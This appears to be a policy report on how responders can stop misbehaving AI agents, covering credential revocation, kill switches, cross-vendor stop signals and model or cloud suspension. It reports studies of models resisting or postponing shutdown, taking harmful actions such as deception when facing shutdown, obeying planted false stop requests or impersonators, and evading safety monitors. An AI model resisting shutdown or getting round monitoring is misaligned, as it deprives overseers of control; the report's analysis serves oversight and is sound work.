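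The authority would have to ask D as well, because it cannot tell from outside which provider the agent uses. That may be manageable, since almost all the agents Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

A malicious operator could rewrite incoming text to remove such codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore also search for combinations of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a conversation, because removing these would make the agent worse at its job. They report near-perfect detection with exact codes when the operator is not trying to hide, and robust results with feature combinations against operators who are. Their tests used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and hacking exercises. Such tests can show whether a search finds the right session, but not how quickly a provider would answer a stranger's request at night.

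The method also works only if the agent is still running and reading text. If the agent chooses whom to contact, the authority must guess where it will go next and plant the text there. The method does not cover models that operators run on their own machines. If an agent uses an open-weight model on a rented server, the cloud company may be the only firm that can identify the customer.

### When an identifier leads to the wrong party

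If the purchasing agent uses a finance clerk's login, the payment company sees only the clerk, and blocking the login stops both. South finds that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and recommends credentials that show which user an agent acts for but identify the agent separately. South also criticises an open registration method in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to tools. The method lets any program register and obtain credentials, which creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

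A stolen credential identifies its owner rather than whoever is using it. Checking the Modal account used in the July attacks, for example, would have led responders to Modal's customer, not to OpenAI. Chan and colleagues warn that people could be falsely accused if investigators rely too heavily on IDs, and advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. An emergency responder can accept more uncertainty than a court because blocking a stolen credential is useful whoever is using it, though it may not fully stop the agent.

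An ID may also name the right deployer without telling responders where the agent is running. The basic ID that Chan and colleagues suggest does not include the agent program's location. If the manufacturer doesn't answer the telephone, responders need to reach company C, which hosts the agent, but the network address leads to C only when the traffic comes directly from C's server. An ID would be more useful in emergencies if it included a telephone number that somebody answers at night and the name of the hosting company.

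### Keeping identities sealed

An ID that contains more information exposes more about the people behind the agent. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. Even if an ID contains no name, services could use it to follow an agent from site to site and learn its user's habits. Attackers could use the same records to pick valuable targets, then plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit most.

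One option is to link an identity to an agent without publishing it. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and disclose it only when there is cause, much as internet service providers can give police information about a customer during a criminal investigation. Such disclosure can be slow, particularly if it needs a warrant.

In an emergency, responders mainly need the agent to stop, and may not need its owner's name. Chan and colleagues allow for an intermediary that uses the owner's identity without revealing it. The intermediary could pass an alarm to the manufacturer at once and release the name later if a court requires it. Chocron and colleagues' search could work the same way, since the model provider can suspend an account without telling anyone whose it is.

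This answers much of the objection to public IDs, but the intermediary's database would remain a target for thieves and overreaching governments. The intermediary would also need staff who can judge at any hour whether an alarm is genuine, because someone could use a false one to halt a competitor's business. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be allowed to make such requests, and on what grounds.

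## How much does revoking an agent's credentials stop?

Once responders know whose agent they are dealing with, revoking its credentials is often the quickest thing they can do. This does not require the agent's cooperation, and the model and servers keep running for everyone else. But the agent can sometimes keep working for an hour or more afterward, because the services it uses may not check whether its credentials are still valid.

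### How an agent gets access

Suppose the purchasing agent's mail company uses the OAuth standard. Access then works as follows:

1. An employee of the manufacturer logs in and allows the agent program to read and send mail.
2. The mail company's authorisation server, the system that issues its credentials, gives the program two tokens. The access token opens the mailbox and often lasts about an hour. The refresh token lasts longer and serves only to obtain new access tokens.
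3. The program attaches the access token to each request it sends to the mail service.
4. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get another. Nobody has to log in again, so the agent can run for weeks on one approval.

The agent may also pass some of its access to a sub-agent, which handles part of the job, such as comparing quotes. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a method in which the agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the authorisation server, which issues a new token that names the user and the agent separately. South describes other token formats that let an agent make a more limited version of its own token without contacting the issuer. This avoids a delay, but the issuer may have no record of the new token. If the user later withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear way to communicate the withdrawal down the chain immediately.

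### Why a revoked agent can keep working

Revoking the refresh token prevents the agent from renewing its access token. Whether the current access token keeps working depends on how the service checks it. Some access tokens are reference numbers that the service must look up with the authorisation server, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Others are self-contained, carrying the permissions, the expiry time and the issuer's signature. The service can check these without contacting the issuer, so it continues to accept the token until it expires.

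The internet standard for revocation allows both designs. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers that follow the standard to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. Microsoft's login system, Entra ID, uses self-contained tokens because, according to Microsoft, an extra message to the issuer for every request would be too expensive at its scale. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which reports research by the security company ERNW, an administrator who disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens may have to wait up to 90 minutes for the last access token to expire.

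Suppose a company runs many agents whose access tokens last 60 minutes and were issued at random times. At noon, it blocks renewals but leaves the current tokens valid. Those tokens have between zero and 60 minutes left, with an average of 30. If each agent acts once every two seconds, it can take 900 more actions on average. At 12:45, about a quarter of the agents still have access.

The average number of actions an agent takes after revocation is its token's lifetime divided by twice the time between actions. With 5-minute tokens, an agent that acts every two seconds takes 75 more actions on average and 150 at most. This assumes that agents use each token until it expires. An agent that renewed its 60-minute token every half hour would have 45 minutes left on average, enough for 1,350 actions.

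Five-minute tokens need twelve times as many renewals as 60-minute ones, and a short failure at the issuer would lock out healthy agents as well. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". South suggests limiting the number of actions instead of the time. A token good for 20 payments would cap the damage however fast the agent works, but somebody has to keep a total across services, because services that check tokens separately can each count only their own requests.

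### Work already under way

Revoking an agent's token ends its access but does not cancel what the agent has already started. Suppose that on Thursday the purchasing agent schedules a payment for Friday and hands some work to a sub-agent at another company. That night, the manufacturer revokes the agent's token and shuts down its program. The payment company may still pay on Friday, because it accepted the instruction while the token was valid and has no reason to check again. The sub-agent may also keep working if it has its own credential.

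*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to close these gaps. The owner first retires the agent's authority at its source, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each service then installs a "fence", a check that runs when an action becomes final and rejects any action that depends on the retired authority. The services also report what they accepted before installing the fence. A coordinator compares the messages sent with the messages received, because an instruction might be in transit between two services that both appear idle. If a service cannot supply this evidence, the coordinator records the result as indeterminate rather than assuming success.

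In tests of the design, an action scheduled before the stop still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authority at its source. It failed in both runs that added a fence. These small software tests involved no real service providers, so they support the logic of the design but cannot show how it would perform across several companies. The guarantee also covers only services that take part. If a payment company offered no way to query, block or confirm a pending payment, the result would be uncertain.

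Cutting off every sub-agent could also stop work for other customers, since one sub-agent may serve several. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a method that preserves a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. Zhu and Wang add that the agent must explicitly switch to that authorisation. Otherwise, it could finish the first customer's work under the second customer's permission.

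### Sending a revocation to other companies

A revocation at one company has little effect elsewhere unless the other companies hear about it. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to tell them. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the messages, including ones for a revoked session and a changed credential. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is intended for "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents.

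Suppose the manufacturer uses an identity provider, a company that handles its logins to other services. When an administrator disables the agent there, the identity provider sends the mail company a signed message that names the account and the event. The mail company checks the signature, finds the matching session and ends it. This can take seconds, but only if the identity provider and the mail company have set up the connection beforehand and the mail company can end a session on demand.

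The OpenID Foundation made both specifications final in September 2025. The following month, developers tested eight implementations together, according to the foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). Google, Jamf and Omnissa passed as senders, while Okta and one of SGNL's products passed as both senders and receivers. Receivers matter more in an emergency because they cut off access. Google (2025) announced a closed beta of a receiver for its Workspace mail and office services, which was still in closed beta in July 2026, according to WorkOS's *Continuous access evaluation and B2B SaaS. Here's what to build* (2026). WorkOS, which sells login software, describes adoption as early and uneven and says most business applications check a user's access only at login.

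The minimum requirements for compatible products are also unfinished. A public review of them began in July 2026, but the working group decided in September to revise them and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

Microsoft has the longest record with this approach, having made its own version generally available in January 2022. In one of the few outside tests of it, ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33 supported revocation by signal. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, and Azure Resource Manager, which controls cloud servers, showed no sign of support.

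Among the services that did, SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online, the mail service, often took up to five minutes, long enough for the agents in the example above to take 150 actions. ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these times are rough.

The arrangement also depends on the program that requests the token. A program can request an ordinary token, which signals do not affect, even from a service that supports them, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs regularly did this. Microsoft allows tokens that signals do affect to last up to 28 hours. If no signal arrived, an agent with a 28-hour token would have an average of 14 hours left, or 25,200 actions. Only 7 of the 33 services issued these longer-lived tokens.

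Most of those results concern people's accounts. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes narrower protection for software accounts. This protection applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the shared interface to many Microsoft services, and excludes managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages. Other companies have no public way to connect their own services to the system.

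*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed a simpler approach, a standard request that one company could send another to revoke every credential a given user holds. The draft expired in August without becoming a standard. It made revoking access tokens optional, and a success reply meant only that the process had begun. Because one request can log a user out everywhere, Parecki also warned that attackers could abuse it and advised limiting which users each sender may name.

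### What corporate kill switches cut off

Several companies sell emergency stops for the agents a business runs. Okta's acts on tokens, MuleSoft's on network traffic, and NVIDIA's OpenShell on the closed environment the agent runs in. These products have no overarching design standard, according to TechTarget.

| Product | What the stop does | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | Prevents the agent from getting new tokens | Tokens already issued, and credentials from other issuers |
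| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | Blocks the agent's traffic to models and other agents | Connections that do not pass through MuleSoft's software |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Freezes the agent and keeps real credentials out of its reach | Work that other services have already accepted |

Okta describes its kill switch as a manual procedure in which an administrator must disable the agent's record, its linked application and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. Existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Policy violations and strange behaviour do not trigger the switch, although Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written instructions. For the purchasing agent, the delay would include the time somebody takes to notice the problem, complete the three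 steps and revoke any remaining tokens.

MuleSoft's stop works at a gateway, a checkpoint through which a company routes its agents' traffic. MuleSoft claims that it blocks a quarantined agent at all its model gateways at once, so that retries and alternative routes fail, and that one command restores the agent to its earlier state. If the manufacturer routed its traffic to firms A and D through the gateway, the agent would lose both models together, which would solve the failover problem. If the agent could also call D directly with its own key, that call would bypass the gateway. MuleSoft's announcement describes blocking traffic, not cancelling credentials, and gives no test results to support its claims.

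According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, OpenShell gives the agent only placeholder credentials, and a supervisor program outside the agent's closed environment adds the real one when it approves a connection. If the supervisor disconnects, the agent freezes. Restarting the environment produces fresh credentials and invalidates the old ones.

A company could check any of these claims with a drill. TechTarget recommends regular controlled shutdowns that measure response time and confirm that the credentials no longer work. A drill for the purchasing agent would have to include the payment company, because a control panel that shows the agent as stopped cannot confirm that the payment credential no longer works.

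### Permanent keys and separate issuers

Many agents use API keys instead of short-lived tokens. These keys work like passwords for software and often have no expiry date. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the typical agent credential as one that can be copied elsewhere, grants broad access, and works for whoever presents it.

A permanent key can be quicker to revoke than a self-contained token, because the service usually checks the key against its own records at each request. But if nobody remembers to revoke the key, it may still work a year later, whereas a token expires within the hour.

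A company can only revoke the credentials it knows about, and the signing keys left in OpenAI's Artifactory show how easily it can miss some. Ordinary businesses may have worse records. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that most organisations now have agents in use that nobody approved, often without the directors' knowledge, though it presents this as an understanding and gives no survey figures. An agent that an employee set up with a personal key would not appear on the list an administrator uses in an emergency.

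One remedy is a vault, a separate system that holds the real credentials and gives agents only references to them. *AI Identity* points out that the company can then revoke access by cancelling a reference, and that a stolen reference is useless elsewhere. The company also gains a list of what each agent can reach. But the vault protects only the credentials somebody has put in it.

Even with perfect records, no single issuer can cancel all of the purchasing agent's credentials, because they come from the mail company, the payment company, firm A, firm D and company C. The agent's owner has to cancel each one separately or persuade its issuer to do so. If a thousand deployers had the same arrangement, they would have 5,000 credentials to cancel. Delegation makes this harder, because companies have no standard format for recording which agent gave access to which. *AI Identity* reports that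 a NIST project and industry guidelines both treat this as an obstacle to business adoption.

### Revoking authority by contract

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes making revocation both a legal and a technical act. Its system would register each agent under a legally responsible person or company and tie the agent's credentials to contracts that software can read. Checkpoints at companies that deal with the agent would examine those credentials before each transaction.

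A breach of contract, an order from a binding authority or an instruction from the owner could trigger a revocation. The system would then invalidate the agent's credential and every credential derived from it, so sub-agents would lose their authority automatically. It would also notify the checkpoints, which would refuse any further transaction. An unauthorised copy of the agent would have no valid credential of its own, and checkpoints that had received the revocation would refuse the original's.

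Under common law, a business that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound, even after cancelling the agent's token, to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and has not heard that its authority has ended. The paper cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a trader without notice could still hold the principal to the agent's dealings. On this reasoning, the manufacturer might have to pay for bolts that the agent ordered after the revocation, if the supplier did not know about it. An automatic notice to the supplier would reduce that risk, and the system would record when the notice arrived.

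Revoking an agent's credentials stops it only if the other companies check for the revocation. A supplier outside the system would keep accepting the agent's orders, and one inside it that had not yet received the revocation could rely on the credential until it expired. Contracts may also give the other side time to fix a problem, and the system would delay the revocation until that time had passed. The delay is reasonable in a commercial dispute but dangerous if the agent is emptying an account, so the parties would need to agree in advance which emergencies allow revocation without notice.

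The proposal is also at an early stage. The paper leaves the detailed technical specification to future work and lists testing with real data among its open questions. Companies have little reason to install a checkpoint while few agents are registered, which in turn gives owners little reason to register their agents. To give owners a reason, the paper proposes that governments and large organisations deal only with registered agents.

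### Refusing agents at the services they use

The services an agent acts on can refuse its requests no matter which model it uses. The payment company still receives a request for the same account if the purchasing agent switches from firm A to firm D, or if the manufacturer replaces firm B's program or moves to an open-weight model on its own machines. Suspending the agent's account at firm A would not block requests the agent makes using another model. The payment company can also check its own records before it sends money, so it doesn't have to wait for a token to expire, and it can cancel payments it has accepted but not yet made.

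Payment companies are probably the most vendor-neutral place to stop unwanted purchases. Suppose a fault in firm B's program affects a thousand deployers, and 600 of them use the same payment company. If that company could recognise B's program from an agent ID or a signature, it could block the program's payments for all 600 with one rule, whichever models they use. Other payment companies would need to act for the remaining 400.

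New payment standards may let payment companies refuse agents' payments more precisely. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, a user signs a digital mandate that records what the agent may buy, and a second mandate covers the particular purchase. A payment company could refuse any agent payment without a valid mandate. But the user can authorise purchases in advance, and the agent can then produce the second mandate itself when the conditions are met, so someone would also have to cancel the manufacturer's standing permission to buy bolts.

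A mail company is less able to stop an agent than a payment company. It can close the agent's mailbox, but the agent may be able to open another elsewhere, which is much easier than opening a second business payment account. Some agents work through a web browser, clicking the same buttons as a person. South warns that these agents bypass the controls on software access, so a service that notices a problem might have to end the user's whole session, and the agent could return if the browser stores the password.

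A service can refuse an agent only when the agent asks it for something. An agent that is copying files it already has, or running on a machine its owner controls, may not need permission from any outside service. Revoking credentials may also not be enough on its own. Hugging Face, for example, had to repair security flaws as well as revoke stolen credentials.

The companies that run these services are also not always neutral. Google and Microsoft provide business mail and also sell AI models, and Amazon is already in a dispute with Perplexity over a shopping agent. Such a company could refuse a competitor's agents faster than its own, or describe a commercial block as a safety measure. A small payment company might instead be too reluctant to refuse agents, because it loses a customer with every wrong refusal.

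## Will agents from different makers obey a stop signal?

A stop signal tells the agent itself to halt, while revoking credentials and refusing requests act on the services around it. If every agent recognised and obeyed the same signal, responders could halt agents from many vendors without first finding the companies behind them. No such signal works across all vendors today. The nearest equivalents are cancel messages, which ordinary software handles, and written instructions, which a model has to read and follow.

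### Cancel messages between programs

Two widely used protocols include a cancel message. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a program cancel only its own tool requests that appear to be still running. The tool's server "should" then stop work, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement. The draft specification makes support for cancelling optional and lets a server ignore the message if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The purchasing agent's program could use this message to cancel a stock search, but nobody could use it to stop the agent itself.

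The other protocol, Agent2Agent, lets one agent delegate a task to another company's agent. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). The delegating agent sees the task's ID and status but not the other agent's model, tools or memory. It can ask to cancel a task in progress, and gets an error if the task has already ended. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* qualifies the effect of cancelling with "if supported", so the delegating agent cannot count on a cancel request working.

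Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the manual for one product that uses the Agent2Agent protocol, warns that a reply with the status "canceled" acknowledges the intention to cancel but does not prove that an active worker has stopped.

Suppose the purchasing agent has asked another company's agent to compare quotes. The manufacturer can cancel that task, but the payment company cannot, because it has neither the task's ID nor a login for the other agent. Cancelling the task also doesn't stop the other agent, which carries on with its remaining tasks.

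### Instructions the model has to follow

A written instruction can reach any agent that reads text, whichever protocol it uses. KILLSWITCH.md's *AI Agent Emergency Stop Protocol* (2026) proposes a text file that a developer places in an agent's project folder. The file lists limits, such as $50 of spending, and forbidden actions, such as deleting a database. It also sets out three responses: slowing down, pausing and stopping completely.

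The file comes with no software to enforce it. A $50 spending limit, for example, is enforced if the developer writes code that adds up the agent's spending and stops it at $50. Otherwise, the limit works only if the model follows it. The agent reads the file when it starts, so it is better suited to setting rules in advance than to halting an agent that is already running. No standards body has adopted the file, though its publisher calls it an open standard on a web page that also offers the domain name for sale.

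Even if a model agrees to stop, a program must act on its answer. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. One researcher pressed an agent until it agreed to leave a chat server. The agent announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it answered again whenever somebody new addressed it, because it had no way to halt its own processing. When its owner told it to stay, it agreed immediately.

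### Seven models in the middle of a task

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a stop request during a task. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through and added a request to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check that the request carried a trusted operator's digital signature.

The tasks came from three collections. SWE-bench Verified has software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 has jobs to do on the command line, and SWE-chat has recorded sessions with real developers. The design combined 50 tasks from each collection with six wordings of the request, ten cut-off points and seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose to stop.

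| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Fable 5 | 97.1 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3 | 94.1 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4 | 73.9 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6 | 71.5 | 97.4 |

On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek postponed, refused or kept working in 8.5% of trials, and gave no usable answer in another 20.0%. Biyani and colleagues count only the 8.5% as non-compliance. That is reasonable for a study of resistance, but responders in an emergency would have to follow up on both kinds of cases.

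Suppose 700 agents run in equal numbers on the seven models and respond to a stop signal as those models did on Terminal-Bench. About 631 would stop, 26 would not comply and 43 would give no clear answer. Most of the 69 agents in the last two groups would be running on Qwen or DeepSeek. Real agents do many other kinds of work, so these numbers only illustrate how uneven the response could be.

Another AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the agents' stated reasons, which may not be what caused the behaviour. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39%), followed by putting the task first (22%). On SWE-bench, just over half of the replies included no reason, and in 14% the agent said the work was nearly finished.

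Doubt about who sent the request does not explain all the non-compliance. In SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the agent had received confirmation that the signature was genuine. Qwen failed to comply with 18% of the plain "stop now" requests in SWE-chat, the highest rate there for any combination of model and wording. Some non-compliant replies look more like confusion than resistance. Across all the models, nearly half of the classified non-compliant replies to the plain "stop now" request accepted the order and then chose "postpone" instead of "stop".

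Compliance also varied with the wording of the request. In all three collections, agents disobeyed least often when the request explained that the team had cancelled the task. On SWE-bench, they disobeyed most often when warned that they had almost used up their budget, and Kimi treated one such warning as a reason to hurry. A stop signal may therefore work better if it makes clear that nobody wants the work any more, although the six requests differed in several ways at once.

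Biyani and colleagues blocked the agents' commands and recorded their answers, so a reply of "stop" does not show that a running program would have ended. They also tested only what happens once a stop request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant.

### Genuine and false requests

Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without the signature check, and separate trials in which they planted false stop requests in files and search results that the agent read while working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench. A high number in the last column means failure.

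| Model | Non-compliance with check | Non-compliance without check | False requests obeyed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |

Without a check, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey false ones. Fable 5 and Qwen ignored almost all the false requests but also many genuine ones. In the mixed population of 700 agents, the number that fail to comply would rise from about 26 to 121.

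A signature check avoids much of this trade-off, but only if the agent already knows whose signature to trust. The experimenters supplied that information in every trial. Agents from different vendors have no trusted operator in common, so a stop order can't be proven genuine to all of them until there is agreement on who may issue one.

Shapira and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which an agent obeyed the wrong person. A researcher changed their display name to the name used by the agent's owner. The agent noticed the deception in the channel where it had already been talking with the researcher, because the researcher's account number had not changed, but it accepted the researcher as its owner in a new private channel.

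In their summary of the case, Shapira and colleagues list a system shutdown among the orders the agent obeyed, but in their caption to the exchange they describe only the start of preparations for one. The researcher also got the agent to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

### Why other experiments report such different rates

The highest published rates of resistance come from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

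The models in those runs had no instruction to accept the shutdown. When the experimenters added one, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly what they should do, or why the shutdown was happening.

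Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. It is a single study of a harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted after clear instructions came from one model. In an emergency, though, even one widely used model that ignores an ordinary request to stop would be a problem. Newer versions of GPT and Grok almost always stopped in Biyani and colleagues' trials, but the two studies' tests differ too much to show that the models have improved.

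Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *The Shadow Self*. They placed 21 models in invented workplace scenarios that contained no harmful instructions, and another model, GPT-4o, judged what the agents did. In 15.8% of the scenarios where the agent faced shutdown or new restrictions, it took a harmful action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data. The average across all scenarios was higher, at 20.9%.

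The 15.8% therefore doesn't measure how often agents refuse to stop. It would include an agent that leaked a file and then shut down on request, but not one that ignored the request and carried on harmlessly. Schlatter and colleagues counted resistance to an announced shutdown, and Biyani and colleagues replies to a direct request.

The length of a test also affects its result. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats a run as a series of attempts. At each attempt, the agent may exceed its limits, with probability e, or stop safely, with probability g. If the task is impossible to complete and these probabilities stay constant, the chance that the agent exceeds its limits within K attempts is:

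e / (e + g) × [1 − (1 − e − g)^K]

If both probabilities are 5%, a test with one attempt would report a rate of 5%, while a test with ten attempts would report 33% for the same agent. Converting one rate into the other requires a record of each attempt, which few studies publish. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. In 79, the evaluators counted an agent that ran out of attempts as having failed, so the results do not show whether it would ever have stopped.

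### What developers promise

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would require its AI models to accept shutdown. The draft describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but only tests can show whether they do.

Some evidence suggests that training agents to accept shutdown helps. Chen and colleagues found fewer harmful actions in shutdown scenarios than in scenarios that tempted the agent to take shortcuts, where the rate was 26.0%. They suggest this is because developers' safety training has concentrated on shutdown, but they did not test this explanation. Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but have no robust solution yet. Thorstad adds that some proposed technical solutions make models considerably worse at their work, which gives developers a commercial reason not to adopt them.

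Relying on promises from individual developers would also leave gaps in a halt across vendors. Microsoft's code covers only Microsoft's models, and a deployer who runs an open-weight model can retrain it or give it different instructions. If the purchasing agent failed over from firm A's model to firm D's during an emergency, its response to a stop signal would depend on D's training, whatever A had promised. Responders who cannot rely on either firm's model would need a halt that works without the agent's cooperation.

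## What can model providers, cloud companies and utilities switch off?

Several kinds of company can cut off something an agent needs, even if the agent doesn't cooperate. A model provider can refuse the agent's requests, a cloud company can stop the machine running the agent's program, and network operators and utilities can disconnect a whole building. These companies differ in what they can see, how quickly they can act and how many other customers they would disrupt.

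### Suspending a customer, a program or a model

Firm A has the most targeted option, which is to reject the manufacturer's access key. This also stops any other agents that use the same key. Because Firm A can read the requests, it can tell better than any company further down the chain what the purchasing agent is trying to do.

A suspension may not even stop the agent from using that model. A customer who loses an account with Anthropic, for example, might still be able to use the same model through Amazon's cloud.

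If firm B's program is at fault, firm A can block the program for all its customers. If the program starts every request with the same standing instructions, A can find those requests with a simple text search, at least until a deployer rewrites the instructions. A classifier that judges what the agent is doing is harder to evade, but it makes mistakes. Suppose A receives a million requests an hour, and 10,000 of them come from faulty agents. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 9,900 faulty requests and 9,900 harmless ones.

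A provider that withdraws a model does not need to tell customers apart, because all of them lose access. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in under five hours in June, but users then waited 19 days for it to return.

A few developers could affect a large share of agents by withdrawing their models, since almost all the products in Staufer and colleagues' survey depend on one of three model families. However, the survey cannot show how many running agents depend on each developer. Withdrawing all three families would also cut off everyone who uses those models for other purposes.

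### OpenAI's procedure since July

On June 27, OpenAI's staff had an alert in front of them and let the test continue. The company has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the new procedure:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
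2. The investigators examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring brings up the activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
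4. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November, carries out the stop. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the servers check its permission and reject the request.

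OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a decision to stop or pause a job may not take effect for up to 35 seconds. This is because the servers keep a temporary copy of each job's permission, much as a service may keep accepting an access token after its issuer has revoked it. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

If every step took its full time, the procedure would last about an hour. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 1,800 actions in that hour, compared with 9,900 in the five and a half hours that OpenAI needed on July 19.

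An automatic stop would remove most of the remaining delay. In September, OpenAI told Axios that it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and by November, according to 凤凰网, its monitors could pause some jobs without waiting for a person. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants have long used systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. But monitoring AI agents is harder than measuring something like pressure in a refinery, because it requires interpreting behaviour that the agent may be trying to hide.

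A 35-second stop doesn't help against an attack that never raises an alert, and Anthropic's tests show that monitoring can miss many attacks. According to Axios, the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time, caught 12 on only some runs, and missed 20 every time. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

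OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though the company made this reconstruction knowing about the attack. Its staff had already received a warning two weeks before the break-in, so the duty to pause when in doubt may matter more than the earlier alert.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails or somebody tampers with it. This prevents an agent from escaping a halt by disabling the switch, but a fault in Control Room can interrupt all the research that depends on it. OpenAI can tolerate such an interruption more easily than a hospital whose agents depended on a similar switch.

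The published time limits apply mainly to OpenAI's own research. In August, OpenAI required the monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. It also required the monitoring for all tool use by Astra, a stronger model then in development. Control Room covers research jobs too. OpenAI says it has separate ways to withdraw the models it serves to customers.

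OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (November 18). But monitoring a customer's agent does not commit OpenAI to pausing it within 30 minutes.

These safeguards require extra computing and interrupt research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. After the July attack, OpenAI also suspended research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. Many of those runs were still on hold in mid-August. Even when a broad halt takes only seconds, a developer has a reason to hesitate if it expects the restart to take weeks.

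### Stopping a rented server

Company C can stop the server that runs the purchasing agent's program or suspend the manufacturer's whole account. Either should take minutes once C knows which server or account to stop. C can measure how much data each server sends and receives, but encryption hides what the program's messages to firm A, the mail company and the payment company say. A program that spends most of its time waiting for replies from a model elsewhere looks much like other business software.

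C therefore depends on somebody else to report the problem. The payment company could send C the network address and time of each suspicious payment, and C could match these to a customer. Cloud contracts generally allow the provider to suspend a customer who threatens security or breaks its rules, so C could act without the manufacturer's consent. C would still have to decide whether to believe the payment company, and a mistaken suspension could stop a factory.

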